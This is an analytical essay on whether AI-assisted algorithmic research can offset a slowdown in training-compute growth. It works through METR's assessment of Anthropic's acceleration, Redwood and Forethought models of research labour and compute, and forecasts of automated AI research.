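Time saved is the easiest of these to measure, but the furthest from what matters here. METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of people working with coding agents, and treats these savings as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity. One reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. Suppose a chart would take an engineer ten hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, but is only worth two hours of the engineer's time. The time saving is tenfold, but the gain in value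 is only twofold, because the engineer got two hours' worth of value from one hour of work. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates, since engineers without AI would build less or build something different.

Output per researcher is harder to pin down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a claim about Anthropic's Mythos model, defines a measure called "serial labor acceleration". This is how much faster a company's employees would have to do everything, including thinking and holding meetings, to leave the company equally well off if they lost their AI tools. Making everyone four times as fast is worth much more than hiring four times as many people. Serial labor acceleration also has little to do with the share of work that AI does. A company where AI does 90 per cent of the work is usually nowhere near ten times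 as fast.

Individual and company figures can differ widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Anthropic staff reported being about 12 times as productive with AI, while the company's benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that individual gains aren't company-wide acceleration.

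### Why a coding speed-up shrinks

In the example, researchers finish the coding tasks they give to AI ten times as fast. Some of those tasks weren't worth doing by hand, so suppose AI makes the coding they would have done anyway only five times as fast. That coding used to take 20 hours of a 40-hour week and now takes four. The other 20 hours of reading, planning and discussion take as long as before. The same week's work now takes 24 hours, so each researcher is 40/24 = 1.67 times as productive.

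Redwood Research guesses that research effort is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour means the speed at which employees work. Because the researchers still share the same chips, a 1.67x rise in labour raises research effort only 1.32x. On these assumptions, even instantaneous coding would only double output per researcher and raise research effort 1.46x, so faster coding could never reach 1.96x.

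That is too pessimistic in one respect, because it fixes the proportions of coding and other work. Researchers who can code faster will change how they work, for instance by testing an idea instead of debating it. Kwa shows that a change of this kind must have happened at Anthropic if its reported eightfold rise in code output is real and the new code is comparable to the old. If researchers had previously spent half their time coding and the proportions had stayed fixed, code output could not have doubled.

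Kwa instead assumes that output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code makes a researcher 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as productive. This result barely changes if coding and other work are moderately better or worse substitutes for each other. Code quality could change it more. In an early-2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a given issue, though the estimate is imprecise. Correcting for the extra lines, and for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, lowers the result to about two. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but according to the note, others at METR disagree.

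With Redwood's exponents, the uncorrected 2.83 becomes a 1.77x gain in research effort. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. To reach a research speed-up of 1.96, employees would have to work 3.4 times as fast on Redwood's central guess, 2.6 times as fast if the exponent is 0.7, and over nine times as fast if it is 0.3.

If AI multiplies research effort by 1.32, algorithms initially improve 1.32 times as fast. As with any constant boost, this gain in speed fades, and algorithms end up about 1.75 times as efficient as they would have been.

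Progress may also stall sooner if AI helps with only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already reaches 50 per cent of their theoretical speed, AI can at most double the code's speed, however many AI programmers work on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

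Finally, AI assistance speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training compute. In the central case, algorithmic progress supplies 44 per cent of the growth in effective compute, so if it becomes 1.32 times as fast, capabilities advance 1 + 0.32 × 0.44 = 1.14 times as fast.

Leaving out this last step, from research speed to overall progress, causes confusion. Kwa calculates that doubling the speed of AI research takes employees who work 3.5 times as fast, and applies this to a threshold that Anthropic had set for its overall progress. Redwood uses the same exponents but includes the last step, and gets 5.3 times. Redwood estimates that the AI Futures Model would imply about 8 times. Anthropic's own statement implied around 40 times, but in the units of an informal staff survey, and Redwood is very sceptical of it.

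### What coding labour is worth in the AI Futures Model

Coding plays an even smaller role in the AI Futures Model. One of its developers estimates that a company with 100 times as much human coding labour would get roughly twice the research effort. Its research effort could rise at most 15-fold, however much coding labour it added.

The model assumes that extra coders get in each other's way, so 100 times as many coders do only as much as the original team would at ten times the speed. That tenfold speed-up then only doubles research effort, because experiments still need compute and someone has to decide which ones to run. Redwood's estimate looks different but gives a similar result. If coding is half of all research labour, Redwood's exponent for coding alone is about 0.28, so ten times the coding speed gives 1.9x.

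These low returns affect the model's forecasts. The AI Futures Project now predicts that coding will be fully automated three to five years later than its previous model predicted, in significant part because it expects smaller research speed-ups before then.

### The constant-elasticity model

The 15-fold ceiling comes from a formula that economists use for production with two inputs. Let L be research labour, K experiment compute and Y the speed of research, each measured relative to its present level. Then

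Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets how much compute matters compared with labour. The parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. Instead of ρ, economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how much a company shifts its mix of inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent, and the formula assumes this response is the same for every mix.

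If ρ is above zero, labour and compute are good substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), the kind Redwood uses, in which extra labour always helps but by less and less. If ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed, research can then never go faster than α^(1/ρ) times its present speed.

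The table shows how much faster research goes with more labour and the same compute, if α is one half.

| ρ | σ | 10x labour | 100x | 900x | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | No limit |

The AI Futures Model uses a ρ of about −0.155. With a weight on compute of roughly two-thirds, this value reproduces both the twofold gain from 100 times the coding labour and the 15-fold ceiling. The ceiling hardly matters in practice, because even a million times the coding labour would give only about a fivefold gain.

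### Whether compute sets a ceiling

Epoch AI has used this kind of model to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop AI research from accelerating through software improvements alone. Its example used an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, unlimited AI labour could make it only about six times as fast.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that economists' estimates of ρ probably don't apply to AI research. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also count workers without allowing for some being smarter or faster than others. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times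 as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee rather than its median one.

Forethought adds that labour replaces capital more easily over longer periods, since companies reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in only days or weeks. There are also several ways to improve AI, and it is enough for one of them to avoid the compute bottleneck.

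Its most interesting argument is that compute matters to research only because experiments run on it. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Successful research therefore increases the number of experiments a company can run, an input that was assumed to be fixed.

Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would let research accelerate a great deal before compute held it back. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without extra hardware. I find its case against using the manufacturing figure convincing, but its case for a ρ above −0.2 depends heavily on judging ceilings below 30 to be implausible, which is close to what the two sides disagree about.

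The past decade is also evidence against compute and research staff being strong complements, at least in the simple version of the model. Compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than research staff over that time. If each were nearly useless without more of the other, a shortage of researchers should have made extra compute almost worthless by now, and companies would be spending a falling share of their budgets on compute, which they clearly aren't.

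The harder objection, raised earlier, is that useful experiments may have to grow with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't then let a company run more of these experiments, because they make the training runs more effective by the same factor. The historical argument is also much weaker in this case, since training runs have grown along with total compute. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years without algorithmic progress slowing, and that researchers can often extrapolate from smaller tests.

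*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* reports two conflicting estimates of σ, both from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If labour and compute are good substitutes, a company should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. Measuring that response gave a σ of 2.58. Counting near-frontier experiments instead of compute gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

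We can't really choose between the two from these data. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the researchers had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that if the true ratio has changed, the result for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption makes the number of experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with experiments using about nine times as much compute as final training runs.

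Researchers who do this work also disagree. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, while compute grew as usual. This would multiply cognitive labour by 900. The five guessed that overall AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

One interviewee said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so extra labour wouldn't bring enormous gains. Small experiments looked more promising, because they mainly require people's time for coding. But some methods don't work at small scale. Training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2, for example, although it works well on GPT-3. Another interviewee said that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular use, is limited more by talent than by compute. The five interviewees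 came from Forethought's own professional networks and stressed their uncertainty, so the range mainly shows that even insiders' estimates differ by a factor of ten.

For the simple requirement, the dispute over ρ matters less than its intensity suggests. With α at one half, making research 1.96 times as fast takes 3.8 times the labour if ρ is 0 and 4.9 times if ρ is −0.4. The requirement becomes hard to meet only if ρ is near −1, when it takes over 40 times the labour. The dispute matters much more if the slowdown lasts. By the third year, AI would have to make research about 33 times as productive to stay on trend, which is just above the ceiling for a ρ of −0.2. Tadepalli's recent model covers only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves the role of experiment compute to future research.

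### Converting an overall speed-up into a research speed-up

Some measurements avoid most of the chain by looking directly at how fast capabilities improve. They need only one conversion. Let C and A be the ordinary yearly growth factors of training compute and algorithms, as before, and let s be the research speed-up. Effective compute ordinarily grows at a rate of ln C + ln A. With AI assistance and unchanged compute growth, it grows at ln C + s ln A. The overall speed-up M is the ratio of the two:

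M = (ln C + s ln A) / (ln C + ln A)

Solving for s gives

s = 1 + (M − 1)(ln C + ln A) / ln A

With C = 4 and A = 3, the final fraction is 2.48/1.10 = 2.26, so each 0.1 of overall speed-up implies 0.226 of research speed-up. The research figure is larger because algorithmic progress supplies less than half of ordinary growth but has to produce all of the acceleration. A research speed-up (s) of 1.96 therefore gives an overall speed-up (M) of 1.42.

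Slowing compute growth from 4x to 1.4x removes 42 per cent of the growth rate of effective compute. AI assistance that multiplies that rate by 1.42 while compute is still growing fast adds just enough to offset the later slowdown.

| Overall speed-up, compute still growing 4x | Research speed-up if A is 2x | 3x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
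| 3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The overall speed-up needed to meet the simple requirement varies less with A than the required research speed-up does. The overall speed-up is 1.50 if algorithms ordinarily improve 2x a year, 1.42 at 3x and 1.33 at 6x, while the research speed-up falls from 2.5 to 1.6 over the same range. The corrected research speed-up of about 4, for the third year of a slowdown, corresponds to an overall speed-up of 2.3, assuming AI helps research as much when compute is scarce as it did before.

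Redwood's conversion gives a larger overall speed-up than the central case because Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms. If compute grows 4x a year, algorithms would have to improve 16x a year to account for that share, which is well above most estimates for the frontier. A serial labour acceleration of 4 speeds up overall progress 1.75x on Redwood's figures, but only 1.5x in the central case.

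Forethought's interviewees were also estimating overall progress. Their range of 2x to 20x becomes a research speed-up of 3.3x to 44x in the central case. With ρ at 0 and equal weights, 900 times the labour would give a speed-up of only 30x. The most optimistic answers, at 44x, therefore imply that labour matters more than compute or can replace compute fairly easily.

The date of the measurement matters as much as the formula. Once compute growth has fallen to 1.4x, a research speed-up of 1.96 makes capabilities advance 1.73 times as fast as they would without AI, because algorithms then account for a larger share of the growth. That pace only matches the old trend. A reported overall speed-up is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline and the growth rate of compute at the time.

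If compute growth changed while capabilities were accelerating, the effect of that change has to be subtracted before calculating the research speed-up. Suppose capabilities advance 1.42 times as fast as before, but training compute has also gone from growing 4x a year to 5x. After subtracting the part of the acceleration that came from faster compute growth, the research speed-up is 1.75.

The conversion assumes that the measure of capability is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. Time horizons grow exponentially, so the conversion uses their logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues say that Epoch AI's capabilities index has been close to linear in the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. They use an estimate that each tenfold increase adds about 15 points.

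They add that this evidence comes from training compute and applies to algorithms only if better algorithms act like extra compute at every scale. An index may also exaggerate progress if most of its tasks have easily checked answers, and AI research improves performance on those tasks fastest.

Even a small departure from linearity matters, because the formula multiplies it. If each tenfold increase now adds 20 per cent more points than it did during the baseline period, a measured speed-up of 1.42 is really 1.19, and the research speed-up is 1.4 instead of 1.96.

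## Comparing the requirement with speed-ups measured so far

The best public measurement suggests that Anthropic now improves its algorithms about three times as fast as it did until late 2025, well above the simple requirement of 1.96. In its November 2026 assessment, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI makes Anthropic's algorithmic research about 2.6 times as fast.

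This would offset the first year or so of a compute slowdown, but not the third year, when the corrected requirement is about 4. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, and at the low end of its range Anthropic wouldn't meet even the simple requirement.

### How METR measured progress at Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and the test scores of unreleased models. They didn't try out those models.

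The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.5 to 2.8. If 1.9 is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

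Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The newest internal models make it harder to believe that capabilities jumped once, when Anthropic built Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Infobae explains that the internal models are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model.

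METR's overall judgement also draws on interviews and other internal data. Most of the team settled on a speed-up of about two, with the range of 1.3 to 3 given earlier. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is easy to check whether a model has succeeded.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's records of training compute and tried to work out how much compute, data and algorithms each contributed. A rough calculation supports its conclusion. If training compute had been growing 4x a year and algorithms kept improving 3x a year, compute growth would have had to rise to about 37x a year for capabilities to advance 1.9 times as fast. Nothing known about Anthropic's spending or the supply of chips suggests growth close to that rate.

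Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which is what the required multiplier is about. Outsiders therefore have to work backwards from the benchmark scores.

Since readers have to rely on METR's judgement, its independence matters. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

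### What the estimate implies for research

METR's 1.9 is an overall speed-up, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with the required multiplier. The table does this for the central case, in which compute grows 4x a year and algorithms ordinarily improve 3x. The author calculated the research speed-ups, which are not METR's estimates.

| Overall speed-up | Research speed-up, all causes | Research speed-up if AI caused 80% |
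|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the confidence interval) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 3.0 (METR's high figure) | 5.5 | 4.6 |

The simple requirement of 1.96 corresponds to an overall speed-up of 1.42. The central estimate is well above that, and METR's low figure of 1.3 is below it. Only the figures in the last two rows exceed the corrected requirement of about 4, and none reaches 8, which would eventually be required if compute had driven all past algorithmic progress.

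These comparisons hardly depend on how fast algorithms ordinarily improve. If they improve 2x a year, an overall speed-up of 1.9 implies a research speed-up of 3.7, while the requirement is 2.5. If they improve 6x a year, the same overall speed-up implies a research speed-up of 2.6, while the requirement is 1.6.

Whether AI was already helping Anthropic before October 2025 also matters little. Suppose it had made research 1.2 times as fast during the baseline period. Compared with research without any AI, the present speed-up would then be 3.6 instead of 3.0. But the speed-up needed to keep to the measured trend would rise by the same factor, from 1.96 to 2.35.

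The column for all causes shows whether algorithms at Anthropic are currently improving fast enough to offset a slowdown in compute, since faster improvement can do so whatever its cause. The column for AI alone is a better guide to whether progress will stay fast enough, because some of the other causes may not last.

### Whether the acceleration is real and lasting

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or statistical method. To combine many tests into one index, METR must assume a distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the research speed-up would be only 1.2.

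When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which converts to a research speed-up of 1.9, just short of the requirement. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's recent models look worse by comparison than they are. Without the redacted evidence, readers cannot reliably choose between these explanations.

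A jump in capability could also look like a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fit a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That slope implies a research speed-up of 2.4, or 2.1 if AI caused 80 per cent of it, which still meets the simple requirement but by a much smaller margin. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, which suggests that they are versions of the same underlying model. If so, they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

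A more serious problem is that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have come from training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, which may have given OpenAI the same boost a year earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. No one credited AI coding assistants with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models show no such acceleration in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025.

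On this view, OpenAI accelerated first and pulled ahead, and Anthropic then accelerated and caught up, so the frontier as a whole hasn't accelerated twice. Some of Anthropic's extra speed may have been catch-up progress, which is easier than advancing the frontier and ends once a company reaches it. Adding the two accelerations together would also be wrong, as would comparing Anthropic's present pace with the slow stretch before it while treating OpenAI's faster pace since 2024 as the trend to maintain.

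METR accepts part of this. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But it claims that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. That is possible, but it requires the effect of the earlier causes to have faded while the effect of AI grew, leaving the overall pace at about twice the old one. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI's faster pace lasted, it isn't obvious why the same boost should have faded at Anthropic.

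It matters which explanation is right. A better training method found by human researchers can help offset a compute slowdown, but large-scale reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute. If its gains depend on using more compute every year, they would shrink in a slowdown.

Finally, the index may exaggerate gains in capability, because it relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. If a given increase in effective compute now raised the index by a third more than it used to, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would correspond to a true speed-up of about 1.42, and Anthropic would only just meet the simple requirement. METR also lists errors in the other direction. Some growth rates rose again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world impact grew.

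### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The 80 per cent figure is METR's subjective guess, and METR stresses how uncertain it is. AI assistance alone would meet the simple requirement if it accounted for at least 47 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration. The requirement is therefore met if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, whatever the exact share.

Anthropic's staff don't agree on the share. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. But hiring could explain an acceleration only if Anthropic hired faster than before or hired much better people, because the earlier trend already included ordinary growth in staff.

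The 12-fold productivity gain that staff reported comes from informal Slack polls in October about Anthropic's best internal model. It is twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought.

There was already reason to distrust such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their wording may have influenced the answers. METR added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 19 per cent slower. The tools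 have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

Still, METR's estimate provides a check on the polls. With Redwood Research's exponents, employees would have to work 5.8 times as fast to produce a research speed-up of 2.6. Kwa estimated from the amount of code Anthropic writes that they work 2.5 times as fast, which gives a research speed-up of only 1.7 and an overall speed-up of 1.3. Taking the polls literally gives an overall speed-up of 2.3.

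METR's estimate is between these. Kwa used data from the second quarter of 2026 and counted only the effect of coding agents, so a higher figure for October isn't surprising. But if Kwa's figure were still right, AI assistance would explain only about a third of the acceleration METR measured, and AI alone wouldn't meet the requirement.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic watches for a doubling of its overall rate of progress. A doubling corresponds to a research speed-up of 3.3, so the company would meet the simple requirement for offsetting a compute slowdown well before reaching this threshold.

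In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a doubling. Brinsa describes a less certain private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using the private data, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. (This is an overall speed-up, and its closeness to the required research multiplier of 1.96 is a coincidence. As a research speed-up, it is about 3.2.)

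METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

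Anthropic's published figures have risen quickly. thezvi cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. The Haiku 5.5 card later gave 1.7. These convert to research speed-ups of at least 2.1 and about 2.6, before subtracting the effects of any causes other than AI. METR's main figure of 1.9 uses Anthropic's index and much of the same data, so Anthropic's figures don't independently confirm it.

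In a 5 November post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with much of METR's assessment. He accepted that AI speeds up the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it may also lead Anthropic to leave the same numbers out of its own analysis.

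Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research that Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

The 26 per cent of work that Claude leads can't be converted into a speed-up. If employees used to do all of that work themselves, and it now took them no time, each would get 1.35 times as much done. With Redwood's exponents, that would make overall progress only 1.08 times as fast. But much of what Claude leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done, and the calculation leaves out Claude's help with the other 74 per cent. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and that it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training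 on its own. The index is better suited to showing how quickly AI's role is changing.

### What researchers expected

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a much smaller speed-up for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi. If he meant overall progress, this converts to a research speed-up of 1.3 to 1.7, which wouldn't meet the simple requirement.

METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. METR explains that ideas get harder to find and that progress depends on growing compute, so a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. The corrected requirement is higher than the simple one for the same reasons. If Anthropic has doubled its pace without faster growth in compute, either AI has supplied that increase or compute matters less to research than the team thought.

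Under the second possibility, the requirement would rise less over time, which would help a company facing a compute slowdown. But the evidence doesn't distinguish well between the two. Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly while its progress accelerated, so the data show only that progress can speed up without *faster* growth in compute, not what happens when that growth slows.

### OpenAI's research tasks

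OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI, measured by how long they would take a person. At a success rate of 80 per cent, that length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the original AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's time horizons had implied. Naam says data from Google also show AI doing worse on real work than benchmarks suggest.

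Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Such tasks are tidier than real work, where the goal may be unclear and a result can be partly useful. Models may therefore improve faster on benchmarks than at real work.

This doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published as much detail. He also compares OpenAI's data with forecasts of very rapid growth, and AI could fall well short of those forecasts and still be improving faster than it used to. The length of the tasks AI can do alone is also a poor guide to how much it helps. At Anthropic, most of the benefit comes from people working with AI, and an assistant can be very useful to them even if it needs frequent correction.

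But Naam's argument does weaken the conversion from capabilities to research speed. METR's 1.9 is based on the kind of tasks he thinks are unrepresentative, and a modest bias in the index would bring that figure down to the requirement. Four months of data from one company can't show how large the bias is. If Anthropic published comparable figures for its own research tasks, they could show whether the faster rise in its benchmark scores has carried over to real work.

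### Why the speed-up may not survive a slowdown

METR measured Anthropic's acceleration while the company was getting more compute every year for training, experiments and AI assistants. Some of the benefit of AI probably depends on that growth.

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. This makes research faster as long as there are chips to run the extra experiments on. If experiment compute grew more slowly, more of those experiments would have to wait, and implementing ideas faster would speed up research less. AI could still help people choose the most promising experiments, but the researcher was describing faster implementation.

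AI assistants also need chips. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. The number is rough, but heavy use of AI agents by thousands of employees does compete with experiments for the same chips. When compute grows quickly, a company can expand both.

METR found no strong evidence that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute, data or new algorithms would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But Anthropic's compute is still expanding, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if its spending levelled off. METR also isn't confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

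The growth law used earlier gives a rough idea of how long the present speed-up would be enough. Suppose compute growth falls from 4x to 1.4x a year, and AI keeps research 2.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. At first, algorithms improve 18x a year and effective compute grows 25x, about twice the 12x needed to stay on the old trend. But research without AI gradually slows for lack of experiments, so research with AI slows too. After about a year, effective compute is growing more slowly than on the old trend. The early surplus keeps it above trend for a little over two years, and then it falls below. With a research speed-up of 3.0, it falls below trend after about three and a half years.

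Even this assumes that AI tools keep improving, because the effect of a constant boost to productivity fades. If the tools stopped improving when compute slowed, algorithmic progress would fall below the required 8.6x a year within about three months, and to about 3.6x after a year. This may be too pessimistic, since METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. But METR was looking at a year when the company's models, and the help its researchers got from them, were improving very quickly.

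## Comparing the requirement with forecasts of automated research

If AI systems fully automated AI research, algorithms would probably improve fast enough to offset a compute slowdown for the first few years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a median estimate that algorithms would initially improve eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, while the simple requirement is about twice as fast. It is less clear how long that pace would last, or whether automation would come in time, since a compute slowdown would also delay automation.

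### How fast automated research would start

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defines full automation as AI being able to do the job of any remote researcher at a leading AI company. To quantify the effect, Forethought assumes the same 900-fold increase in labour as in its 2024 interviews, with 30 AI copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as the researcher.

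Those interviews provide two of its estimates. When asked directly, the interviewees guessed on average that overall progress would be 5x as fast. Forethought attributes half of all progress to algorithms, so it doubles this to get 10x for algorithms. When the interviewees instead estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers came to 28x for algorithms.

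In interviews for the AI 2027 scenario, researchers guessed that their progress would be 40 per cent slower with a tenth of the compute. With some further assumptions, that implies a speed-up of 21x.

Forethought also uses a simple formula that gives labour and compute equal exponents of 0.5. If every researcher thinks 30 times as fast, algorithms improve 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less because they get in each other's way, so the exponent for the number of researchers is 0.3, and algorithms improve 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast. With both changes, algorithms improve 15 times as fast.

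All four estimates are above Forethought's median of 8x. Forethought chose a lower figure because less capable AI will already have made many of the easiest improvements by the time research is fully automated. Its estimates range from 2x to 32x, and it treats each doubling in that range as equally likely.

These speed-ups are relative to the actual pace of 2020–2024, so the right comparison is with the simple requirement of 1.96. The corrected requirements of 4 and 8 are multiples of the pace unassisted research would slow to after years of slower compute growth. If algorithms supply half of progress, as Forethought assumes, they need to improve 1.8 times as fast when compute growth falls to 1.4x, and exactly twice as fast when it stops. Even the lowest speed-up in the range is therefore enough at first.

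The bottom of the range may also be too low. METR's measurements suggest that AI already makes Anthropic's research about 2.6 times as fast, even though Anthropic is still far from full automation.

### What the returns parameter means

Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research labour that has gone into it doubles. "Software" here means everything that improves AI other than more compute, and it doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

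Once AI does the research, better software also means more research labour. If r is above 1, each doubling of software adds enough labour to make the next doubling come sooner. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than labour grows, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In Forethought's model, with compute held fixed, each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The parameter p, about 0.3, measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it at once. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 3 per cent less time than the last. If r is 0.7, it takes 9 per cent more.

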